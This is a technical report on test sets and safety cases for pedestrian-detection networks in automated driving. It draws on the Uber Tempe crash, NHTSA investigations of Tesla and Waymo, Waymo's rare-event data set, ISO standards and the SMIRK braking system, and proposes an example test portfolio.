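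Uber's prediction software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The agency gives this omission as a reason for both the misclassification and the wrong predicted path, so its account does not fully separate perception from prediction.

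The planning software made the outcome worse. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. It also did not brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22. Immediate full braking would probably have made the impact much milder, even with some delay in the brakes.

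The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the classification errors. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Tesla: glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions.

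The regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's "degradation detection". This function should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it failed to recognise common conditions that reduce visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

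Losing track of a vehicle and failing to recognise poor visibility are both perception faults, but a late warning could also come from the way Tesla designed the alerts. A missing warning resembles a failed negative test. NHTSA does not attribute the crashes to path planning.

Tesla began developing an update to the function in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the function. It also asks how many examples in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many true and false positives and negatives each version produced. True negatives can be counted here, unlike in pedestrian detection, because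 the function chooses between two answers, degraded or not.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way.

### Waymo: gates, chains and closed lanes

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's driverless robotaxis, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions seven such collisions that the regulator had cited and nine more that Waymo reported later, none of which caused injuries. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated by 26 December 2024. Waymo says it had identified the problem before the investigation began.

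Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how" its software responded. From this explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the perception function missed a chain or the planner misjudged it.

NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, after 14 months, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). By then the regulator had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). Collisions with barriers continued after the update. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* for April 2025 concerns a gate arm in Atlanta. Another crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed barrier arm in July 2025 and then rolled into it. Because the car had stopped for the arm, a simple failure to detect it is unlikely, although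 the software may have stopped detecting it at close range.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern other situations. In April and May, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in several cases by passing between cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to wrong priorities among freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It is therefore again unclear how much of the fault lay in planning and how much in perception. The remedy addressed both, and all driverless cars had it by 29 June.

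In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of a series of such incidents. Waymo then issued another recall for closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It issued a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. This collision involves planning as well as perception, because the car had to decide what to do after losing sight of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

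NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo software fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The late 2025 update was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

### From a recording to a regression set

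Developers can use recordings of failures to test later versions of the software. They usually find these recordings through a trigger, an event that causes a person or program to mark part of a recording. According to the NTSB, operators in Uber's test cars used a tablet to tag interesting events outside the car, unusual system behaviour and equipment problems. After taking control, they could also mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Software can also mark recordings automatically, for example when the radar reports an object that the camera network does not, or when the bounding box around a pedestrian disappears for several frames and then returns.

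People then select the recordings worth keeping and label them. To turn a missed pedestrian into a test case, they must draw a box around her in every frame from the moment she becomes visible, because the network's own output cannot serve as the label.

Engineers add the labelled case to a regression set, the cases that every new version must pass before release. They run the set after every change because retraining a network to fix one weakness can bring back an old one. Karpathy's collections of chosen images at Tesla worked similarly. Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the term and explain how it identifies regressions.

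According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB after the Tempe crash that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about one recorded case. Engineers can easily replay such a recording to a perception network, but they would need a closed-loop simulation to test the whole car.

Passing the original case also does not show that the network can handle similar ones. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation tested the braking response and not the perception function. *PREPER* (Bakker, 2024) provides a public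 data set and performance measures for perception in situations just before a crash.

A rule that a new version must pass every case becomes harder to meet as the test set grows. If a version has a 99.5% chance of passing each of 200 unrelated cases, it has only a 37% chance of passing them all. Engineers can require a perfect result on a few essential cases and set a minimum pass rate for each group of similar cases. They also need fresh examples from each group.

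### Waymo's set of rare events

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo searched its driving records for a public set of rare situations. They defined 11 categories, including construction zones, pedestrians, unusual objects on the road and manually chosen scenes. To fill them, they combined fixed rules with a multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text. The rules relied on labels that other software had generated automatically, such as detected objects and their tracks. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%. A trial on recent records gave these figures:

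| Stage | Miles of driving | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings in the trial | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automated search | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

The published set has 4,021 segments: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Some cities appear only in the test part, which helps show whether a system works in unfamiliar places. Xu and colleagues give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours. *HERMES* (2026) has since added annotations of the rare situations to the training and validation parts.

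The 0.03% is the share of driving that passed the whole selection, not the frequency of any one situation. It also excludes everything that the automated search missed. Reviewers could estimate how much it missed by watching a random sample of the rejected recordings. If they watched 3,000 miles and found nothing rare, rare situations could still, by the rule of three, make up 0.1% of the rejected miles. That is about 6,400 miles, three times as many as the search and review had found.

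Xu and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from several data sets, and their own set received the highest scores. This supports the claim that the set contains a high proportion of unusual scenes, but scenes that a language model rates as rare are not necessarily difficult for a perception function.

A system may also fail on some cases in a category that its developers have already named. Waymo's researchers listed construction zones as a category in October 2025, but the company's cars still drove into some the following spring. Construction zones can have many different arrangements of cones, signs and lanes.

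### Systems without a separate perception output

Waymo built the set for end-to-end systems, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Developers train such a system as a whole, and it need not produce a list of objects. An engineer might argue that separate perception tests are becoming obsolete, because there are no bounding boxes to compare with labels.

This objection applies to one kind of oracle and doesn't remove the need for several test sets. In WOD-E2E, expert raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a system does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. Several paths can be acceptable, such as braking behind an obstacle or steering around it. Engineers would still need separate sets of ordinary drives, rare scenes and altered images, even if the system outputs a path in all three.

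A program can also get a good driving score without perceiving its surroundings. Xu and colleagues cite studies of the nuScenes data set in which programs did well by extending the car's previous motion, without using camera images. Engineers can test for this by simulating a scene with and without a pedestrian in the car's lane. If the planned path stays the same, the system has ignored the pedestrian. But if she is standing on the pavement, an unchanged path proves little, since the system may have detected her and correctly kept the same path.

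Some jointly trained systems still produce perception outputs. UniAD passes information from a perception module to the parts that track objects and predict their movements, and EMMA can detect objects as well as plan a path. Engineers can compare such outputs with labels, but they must also check that the planned path depends on them, because a system could detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that would hit her.

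Without such an output, engineers lose a convenient way to find the cause of a failure. They may still need a separate perception function to build the tests, as Waymo did when it used automatic labels to search for rare scenes.

### Missing exposure and unnoticed failures

Crash and recall files record failures but usually not how many times a system handled the same condition successfully. Nine crashes would mean one per 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in poor visibility, but one per 111 million if it had driven a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would provide a denominator for FSD's overall crash rate, but not for its rate in fog or glare. Similarly, calculating a failure rate from Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains requires knowing how many such barriers its cars encountered.

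The number of failures is uncertain too. NHTSA suspects its count of the Tesla crashes is incomplete, because limits in the company's data and labels prevented uniform identification. After a single reported incident involving a Waymo car and a school bus in 2025, NHTSA considered earlier, unreported incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times.

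Triggers have a similar weakness, because they record only what a person or program detects. Engineers can estimate how many failures were missed by comparing two triggers on the same recordings. Suppose operators tag 60 perception failures, a check for disagreement between sensors flags 50, and 15 appear in both groups. If the two triggers detect failures independently, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Together they found 95, so they missed about 105.

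The true number could be much higher, because different triggers often miss the same failures. If the car does not detect a pedestrian in dark clothes waiting at the kerb but passes her safely, the operator has no reason to intervene. If the radar also fails to separate her from a parked car behind her, the sensors do not disagree. Engineers would find this failure only by labelling randomly chosen recordings.

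## Case studies and standards: how whole portfolios are specified and judged

Engineers who turn crash reports and fleet recordings into test cases still have to decide which tests a new version must pass, and how well. Standards bodies have published relevant requirements, and researchers have published worked examples. The most detailed is SMIRK, the emergency braking system with an open safety case, because anyone can compare its written requirements with its test results.

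### What the standards require

ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle is broken, for example because a network does not recognise a person under an umbrella. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples for the pedestrian network:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The network reliably detects people who cross in full daylight | The engineers know that the network often misses people under umbrellas |
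| Unknown | Nobody has thought of a person carrying a mattress, but the network would detect her | Nobody has thought of a person carrying a mattress, and the network would miss her |

Under ISO 21448, engineers must reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, to an acceptable level. For known scenarios, they can build test sets, such as corner-case, coverage and robustness sets. They cannot build a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, so they also need evidence from long test drives or randomly varied simulations. A manufacturer therefore needs at least two ways of collecting evidence, but the standard does not prescribe a list of image test sets.

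ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to AI systems, along with ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions. The first edition appeared in December 2024 and includes a life cycle for data sets. In outline, engineers have to:

1. analyse how gaps or errors in the data could make the system unsafe;
2. write requirements for the data that prevent or reduce these problems;
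3. design the data set;
4. collect and label the data;
5. verify that the data meet the written requirements;
6. validate that the data suit their intended use;
7. maintain the data set after release.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists many of the detailed requirements. Engineers must be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. They must derive test cases by a suitable combination of methods, such as testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. Every test case needs pass and fail criteria. Engineers must test the integrated system and, where they can, also test the AI components separately.

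The ISO specification does not require separate test sets for average performance, rare cases and robustness. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Instead, the specification sets out principles, and each project must write its own safety argument based on them. A manufacturer could base that argument on a portfolio of test sets or on one large collection with a pass mark for every slice.

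The University of York's guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is more specific about separating data. AMLAS is a six-stage method for building a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its three data sets:

- Development data, which developers use to train versions of the network and choose between them.
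- Internal test data, which developers use to assess candidates for release. A poor result can send them back for another round of development.
- Verification data, which testers apply only after the developers consider the network ready. Their collection and management must be independent of development.

This division depends on who uses the data and when. It protects the final test from leakage but does not by itself ensure that each set tests something different. However, the verification data in AMLAS also differ in content. Paterson and colleagues write that these data need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to contain problem cases more often than they occur on the road. They say testers should collect the data with an "adversarial mindset".

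An AMLAS verification set resembles a corner-case set more than a performance set, and a score on it does not estimate performance on ordinary roads. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* puts more weight on coverage and requires that the test data not overlap with the training data.

None of these documents requires several test sets divided by purpose. ISO 21448 comes closest, because it distinguishes known from unknown scenarios, and engineers cannot investigate both in the same way.

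### The requirements and data of SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS and ISO 21448. The team chose a very narrow ODD so they could complete a safety case. SMIRK drives in a simulator, on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as very hard to control because the driver has no chance to counteract it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake.

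To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK filters the pedestrian detector's output with a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the detected part of the image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is usually less accurate at reconstructing objects unlike those in the training images, so the software rejects a detection if the reconstruction error exceeds a limit.

The SMIRK safety case contains 20 data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. Many of these requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). The SMIRK team removed the word "sufficient"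 from the completeness requirements to make them more specific. An assessor can check whether the data include people at 10 and 100 metres, but would have to judge whether a range of distances is sufficient.

The team then generated the images. Each of eight human figures went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points, and each of five simple shapes went through 20. Every figure and shape appears in only one of the three data sets:

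| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

One company led the network's development and another led its verification. The verification data also test how well the network handles unfamiliar people, because the development data contain no child and nobody in work clothes. But all three sets show the same simulated road and movements. The verification set has 208,884 images of only three people, so it provides little evidence about the variety of real pedestrians.

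The team also considered severity when balancing the data. In the Swedish statistics that it used, men aged 20 or over make up 39% of the population and 57% of deaths in collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. The team gave them 50% of the scenarios, so that the data would resemble fatal accidents, and raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. This balance applies to the three data sets together, but in the verification set the man, the woman and the child each make up about a third of the images, so an average over that set reflects neither the population nor fatal accidents.

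### What the SMIRK tests found

The team tested the network with and without the filter on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected, up to 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, up to 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, up to 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, up to 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

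The team concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it meets the one in the last row only under the 3% limit used in their results. The written requirement is that the network misses the pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The network alone meets this limit but produces too many false detections. With the filter, it produces few enough false detections but exceeds the 1% limit, so neither version meets all four requirements as written. Two missed frames are not necessarily dangerous when SMIRK processes ten per second, but a safety case should include the reason for raising the limit from 1% to 3%.

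The slices reveal a larger problem:

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Pedestrian at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Most misses of the child do not count against the requirements because the child was more than 80 metres away, but the misses of the construction worker do. The filter caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the 87,012 images with a pedestrian within 50 metres. The network with the filter therefore misses the worker in roughly 9% of the images at that range, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the overall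 miss rate is only 3.2%.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* labels this slice "male pedestrians", but the verification set contains only one man and one woman, so its results cannot separate the effect of gender from that of clothing. Clothing is the likelier cause, because the filter rejects inputs that differ from its training data, which included no work clothes. This matters on country roads, where construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the carriageway.

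With the filter, SMIRK misses 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, where only part of the person is visible. The team expected difficulties there and recorded them in a log of known errors. They set no pass marks for individual slices, although they checked the child separately against three of the limits. Without a pass mark, a poor result on a slice can show engineers a weakness but cannot stop a release.

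The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, and one of these collisions happened at almost the full speed of 58 km/h. In another 13 scenarios, with a simple shape on a collision course, SMIRK never braked. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes and again judged the results successful.

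These tests did not reveal the problem with the construction worker, who appears in only four of the 25 scenarios. Even if SMIRK failed to brake for him 9% of the time, it would pass all four and their four random variations almost half the time. The 25 scenarios also cannot include every pair of values, although the paper says they do, because six appearances and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them.

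### Two worked examples for ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an example network that detects traffic signs. He starts with three safety requirements for stop signs. The network must detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, must rarely report a sign that is not there, and must locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. He then combines these into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

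Replacing the three safety requirements with a single threshold for average precision loses information. Suppose a network detects stop signs in 92% of frames and never draws a false box. Its average precision is 0.92, so it passes a threshold of 0.90 even though it fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins states that engineers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three requirements, but the example shows that they can't do this for 0.90. Setting a separate limit for each requirement would avoid the problem.

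The guide also requires the data to represent every combination of features that can occur. Hawkins lists six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations. His data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, which is not enough to show every class in every combination unless many combinations cannot occur. He reports too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

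The guide's verification data include extra images at the extremes of these features and of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In one of the guide's graphs, a model keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 until the strength of artificial haze reaches 0.5. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues give the same limit for fog in a graph they call illustrative, so the 0.5 limit is best read as an example of how to present a result rather than as a measurement of a particular detector. The SMIRK figures are measurements, but they were made only in simulation.

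*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents an approach from the chip maker Qualcomm. It argues that existing standards give only high-level guidance, and it turns the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into requirements that engineers can measure. Each safety requirement leads to an indicator for the data, and each indicator leads to evidence. The case study uses safety analysis to derive such requirements. Tracing data to requirements in this way helps engineers explain why a data set contains what it does, but a traceable requirement can still be the wrong one. In SMIRK, the team could trace the slice of male pedestrians to a data requirement, and they still accepted the result.

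The similarities between these examples are weak evidence that their approach is right, because many of the same people worked on them. Hawkins and Picardi co-wrote both the study of pedestrian crossings and AMLAS, and Hawkins also wrote the BSI guide. Gauerhof, who led the crossing study, co-wrote the Bosch review that proposed several test sets. The SMIRK team was separate, but it followed AMLAS and adapted requirements from the crossing study.

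### Where a pass mark comes from

The SMIRK team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it was achievable and that the complete system worked with it, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

Hawkins describes a better starting point, the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will encounter over that distance to get the acceptable miss rate. For the pedestrian network, suppose they accept one missed pedestrian per 100,000 kilometres, and the car has to react to a pedestrian once every 10 kilometres. The car then has 10,000 encounters over that distance, so the network may miss at most 1 in 10,000.

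A per-encounter limit cannot be converted directly into a per-frame limit. If a network detects a stop sign in 95% of frames and its misses are unrelated, the probability that it misses three particular frames in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a network that always detects 19 of 20 signs and never detects the twentieth also reaches 95%. SMIRK's rule for five-frame sequences would catch this network, because every sequence showing the twentieth sign would fail.

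Engineers can also set a limit for each part of the ODD. Some safety engineers call such a part a micro-ODD. The overall miss rate is the average of the rates in these parts, weighted by each part's share of encounters. Suppose the overall limit is 1 in 10,000 and the engineers allow each of four conditions a quarter of the misses:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Highest miss rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
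| Dry, full daylight | 80% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Dry, low sun | 15% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Light rain, full daylight | 4.9% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Light rain, low sun | 0.1% | 1 in 40 |

With these limits, the engineers need only about 120 encounters without a miss in light rain with low sun, instead of the 30,000 that a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require. A miss rate of 1 in 40 in those conditions hardly affects the average, but it is dangerous for anyone who crosses the road in them. Engineers who divide the risk this way therefore also need a maximum miss rate that applies in every condition, however rare.

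A further option is to weight each pedestrian by relevance to the car. If vᵢ is the weight of pedestrian i, and dᵢ is 1 when the network detects that person and 0 otherwise, the weighted recall is:

Rᵥ = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Suppose one person stands in the car's path with a weight of 1, and nine people stand on the pavement with weights of 0.1 each. A network that misses one of the ten has an ordinary recall of 90%, whichever one it misses. Its weighted recall is 95% if it misses someone on the pavement and 47% if it misses the person in the path.

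The weights make a single scene easier to judge, but the result over many scenes is still an average. If the network misses the person in the path in 10 of 1,000 such scenes, its weighted recall is still 99.5%. The weights also depend on assumptions about what people will do next, but someone on the pavement can step into the road. A separate limit for people above a certain relevance avoids the averaging. Two examples are the foreground group of Feifel and colleagues, which includes only clearly visible pedestrians close to the car, and SMIRK's limit for people within 50 metres.

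All of these limits depend on how engineers count hits and misses. Hoss wrote his checklist so that engineers would settle such questions before the test, and SMIRK shows why this is necessary. The SMIRK team divided the number of detected pedestrians by the number of images, including 5,880 images within 80 metres that contain no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The network scored 96.1%, which corresponds to a recall of 99.9%. If a tenth of the images had contained no pedestrian, even a perfect detector would have failed the 93% limit.

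The treatment of badly placed boxes is also unclear. By the written definition, SMIRK misses a pedestrian only if it draws no box. But the published hits and misses add up to the total number of pedestrians, so they must include people whose boxes overlapped too little with the label. The same boxes count as false detections, although the team notes that braking would be the right reaction to many of them.

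### Keeping the results separate

Averaging the results from several test sets, for example to compare two versions, can hide a failure in hard cases behind improvements in easy ones, as the single score did in the two-model example. Suppose a new version gains 3 percentage points on each of four sets and loses 10 points on the corner-case set. Its average over the five sets rises by 0.4 points, although it misses many more people in dangerous situations.

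Whatever weights are used to average the test results, enough extra correct detections on ordinary streets can offset missing a child behind a van. The results also have no common unit, since they can include a miss rate per encounter, a change in performance when images are darkened, and a number of false warnings per hour.

Engineers can instead require the network to meet the limit on every test set. As with a growing regression set, each additional test is another chance to reject a good network by bad luck, so the test sets must be large enough to make this rare.

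### An example portfolio

The table below gives an example for the pedestrian network, which works on city streets by day at up to 30 km/h, except in heavy rain. The numbers are invented and do not come from a standard.

| Test set | Purpose | Source of images | Oracle | Pass criterion | Access rule | Update trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Estimate the miss rate in the field | Randomly chosen drives in the ODD | Labelled boxes; a miss is an encounter without three detections in a row | No miss in 30,000 encounters | Only independent testers, for one release decision | Every release test; a change of camera or ODD |
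| Coverage | Find conditions in which the network is weak | Recorded and staged scenes for nine combinations of weather, light and occlusion | Labelled boxes | At most 2 misses in 30 scenes for each combination | Developers see the score for each combination but not the images | A new factor in the list of conditions |
| Corner cases | Check known hazards | New scenes for 20 hazards, such as people under umbrellas | Labelled boxes for people in or near the car's path | No miss in 60 scenes for each hazard | Developers receive similar scenes for repairs, but not these | A new hazard from an accident report or failure analysis |
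| Robustness | Measure the effect of one change | Altered copies of images of 1,000 people | Comparison of the hits before and after each alteration | At most 10 additional misses after any alteration | Developers have the software that alters the images but not the originals | A new camera, lens or type of disturbance |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Check the warning of uncertainty | 300 scenes with a blocked lens or strange object; ordinary drives | Warning expected in the 300 scenes but not on ordinary drives | No missing warning, and at most one false warning in 10 hours | Only independent testers | A change of ODD or warning limit |
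| Regression | Keep old faults from returning | 200 recorded failures | Labelled boxes in every frame | All essential cases, and 95% of the others | Open to developers | Every confirmed failure |

The pass criteria suit the purpose of each test set. Allowing two misses in 30 scenes is lenient, but a network that misses 20% of people in one combination would still fail that test about 96% of the time. A network with a 1% miss rate would fail at least one of the nine combinations only about 3% of the time. The coverage set can therefore reveal a serious weakness without rejecting many good networks. Only the performance set can support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000, and that claim applies only to the average miss rate.

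The limits for the corner-case set are much harder to meet. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 people in every hazard group would have only a 30% chance of completing all 1,200 scenes without a miss. Engineers who consider that miss rate acceptable would have to allow occasional misses and collect more scenes.

### Leakage between the sets

Separate test sets can still share information. If engineers make the robustness set by altering images from the performance set, a developer who investigates a failure in a darkened image also learns what is in the original. Engineers should therefore make the robustness set from images of other streets. Synthetic verification images like those in the BSI guide should likewise not be made from images in the training data, because the network may then do well only because it was trained on the same scene.

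Moving images between sets causes leakage too. Suppose the network misses a cyclist in the performance set, and the engineers add the recording to the regression set so that developers can study it. The performance set is then no longer independent of development, so the engineers have to collect a new one. This is why the performance set's update trigger in the table is every release test.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", a continuous cycle in which software flags likely mistakes in the field, people relabel the recordings, and developers retrain and release the network again. This can quickly use up test material. Engineers can avoid that by assigning each new recording to training or testing before anyone looks at the network's result, and by keeping all recordings of the same encounter in the same set.

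### When the results conflict

A change that improves one result often makes another worse. Within 80 metres, SMIRK's filter reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. The team had rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard and ghost braking as harder for a driver to control. These ratings help explain why the team used the filter, but they do not determine how many extra misses are acceptable for each false detection avoided.

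If no version meets every limit, engineers can improve the network, add another sensor or narrow the ODD. For SMIRK, they could add construction workers to the filter's training data. They would then need new figures in work clothes for the next test, because the filter would have been trained on the old ones. They can also change a limit, provided they justify the new value by the hazard, not the test result. If several versions meet every limit, engineers can choose by a rule they wrote down beforehand, such as taking the version with the fewest misses in the corner-case set.

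### How to divide the labelling effort

In the example portfolio, the performance set contains 30,000 of roughly 33,000 labelled encounters, scenes and people, or about 91%. The smaller sets require more effort than their size suggests, since staging a scene with a partly hidden child takes far more work than labelling one from an ordinary drive. Still, the 91% share raises the question of whether the engineers should devote so much of the portfolio to estimating a single average.

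Engineers can use statistical theory to choose the mix of test scenes only when they want to estimate one quantity, such as overall recall. The theory does not show how many ordinary encounters they should give up for another 60 scenes with umbrellas, because that depends on how many dangerous faults each set would reveal. Abbaspour and colleagues describe methods for planning data collection so that test cars cover the required conditions in as few kilometres as possible. These methods take the list of conditions as given and do not show which conditions matter most for safety.

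SMIRK cannot settle the question either, because its simulator labels every image automatically at almost no cost. A useful experiment would give several teams the same budget, let them divide it differently between test sets, and count the dangerous faults that each team's tests missed but that appeared when its network drove on new roads. None of these case studies makes this comparison, so engineers currently have to divide the effort by judgement.
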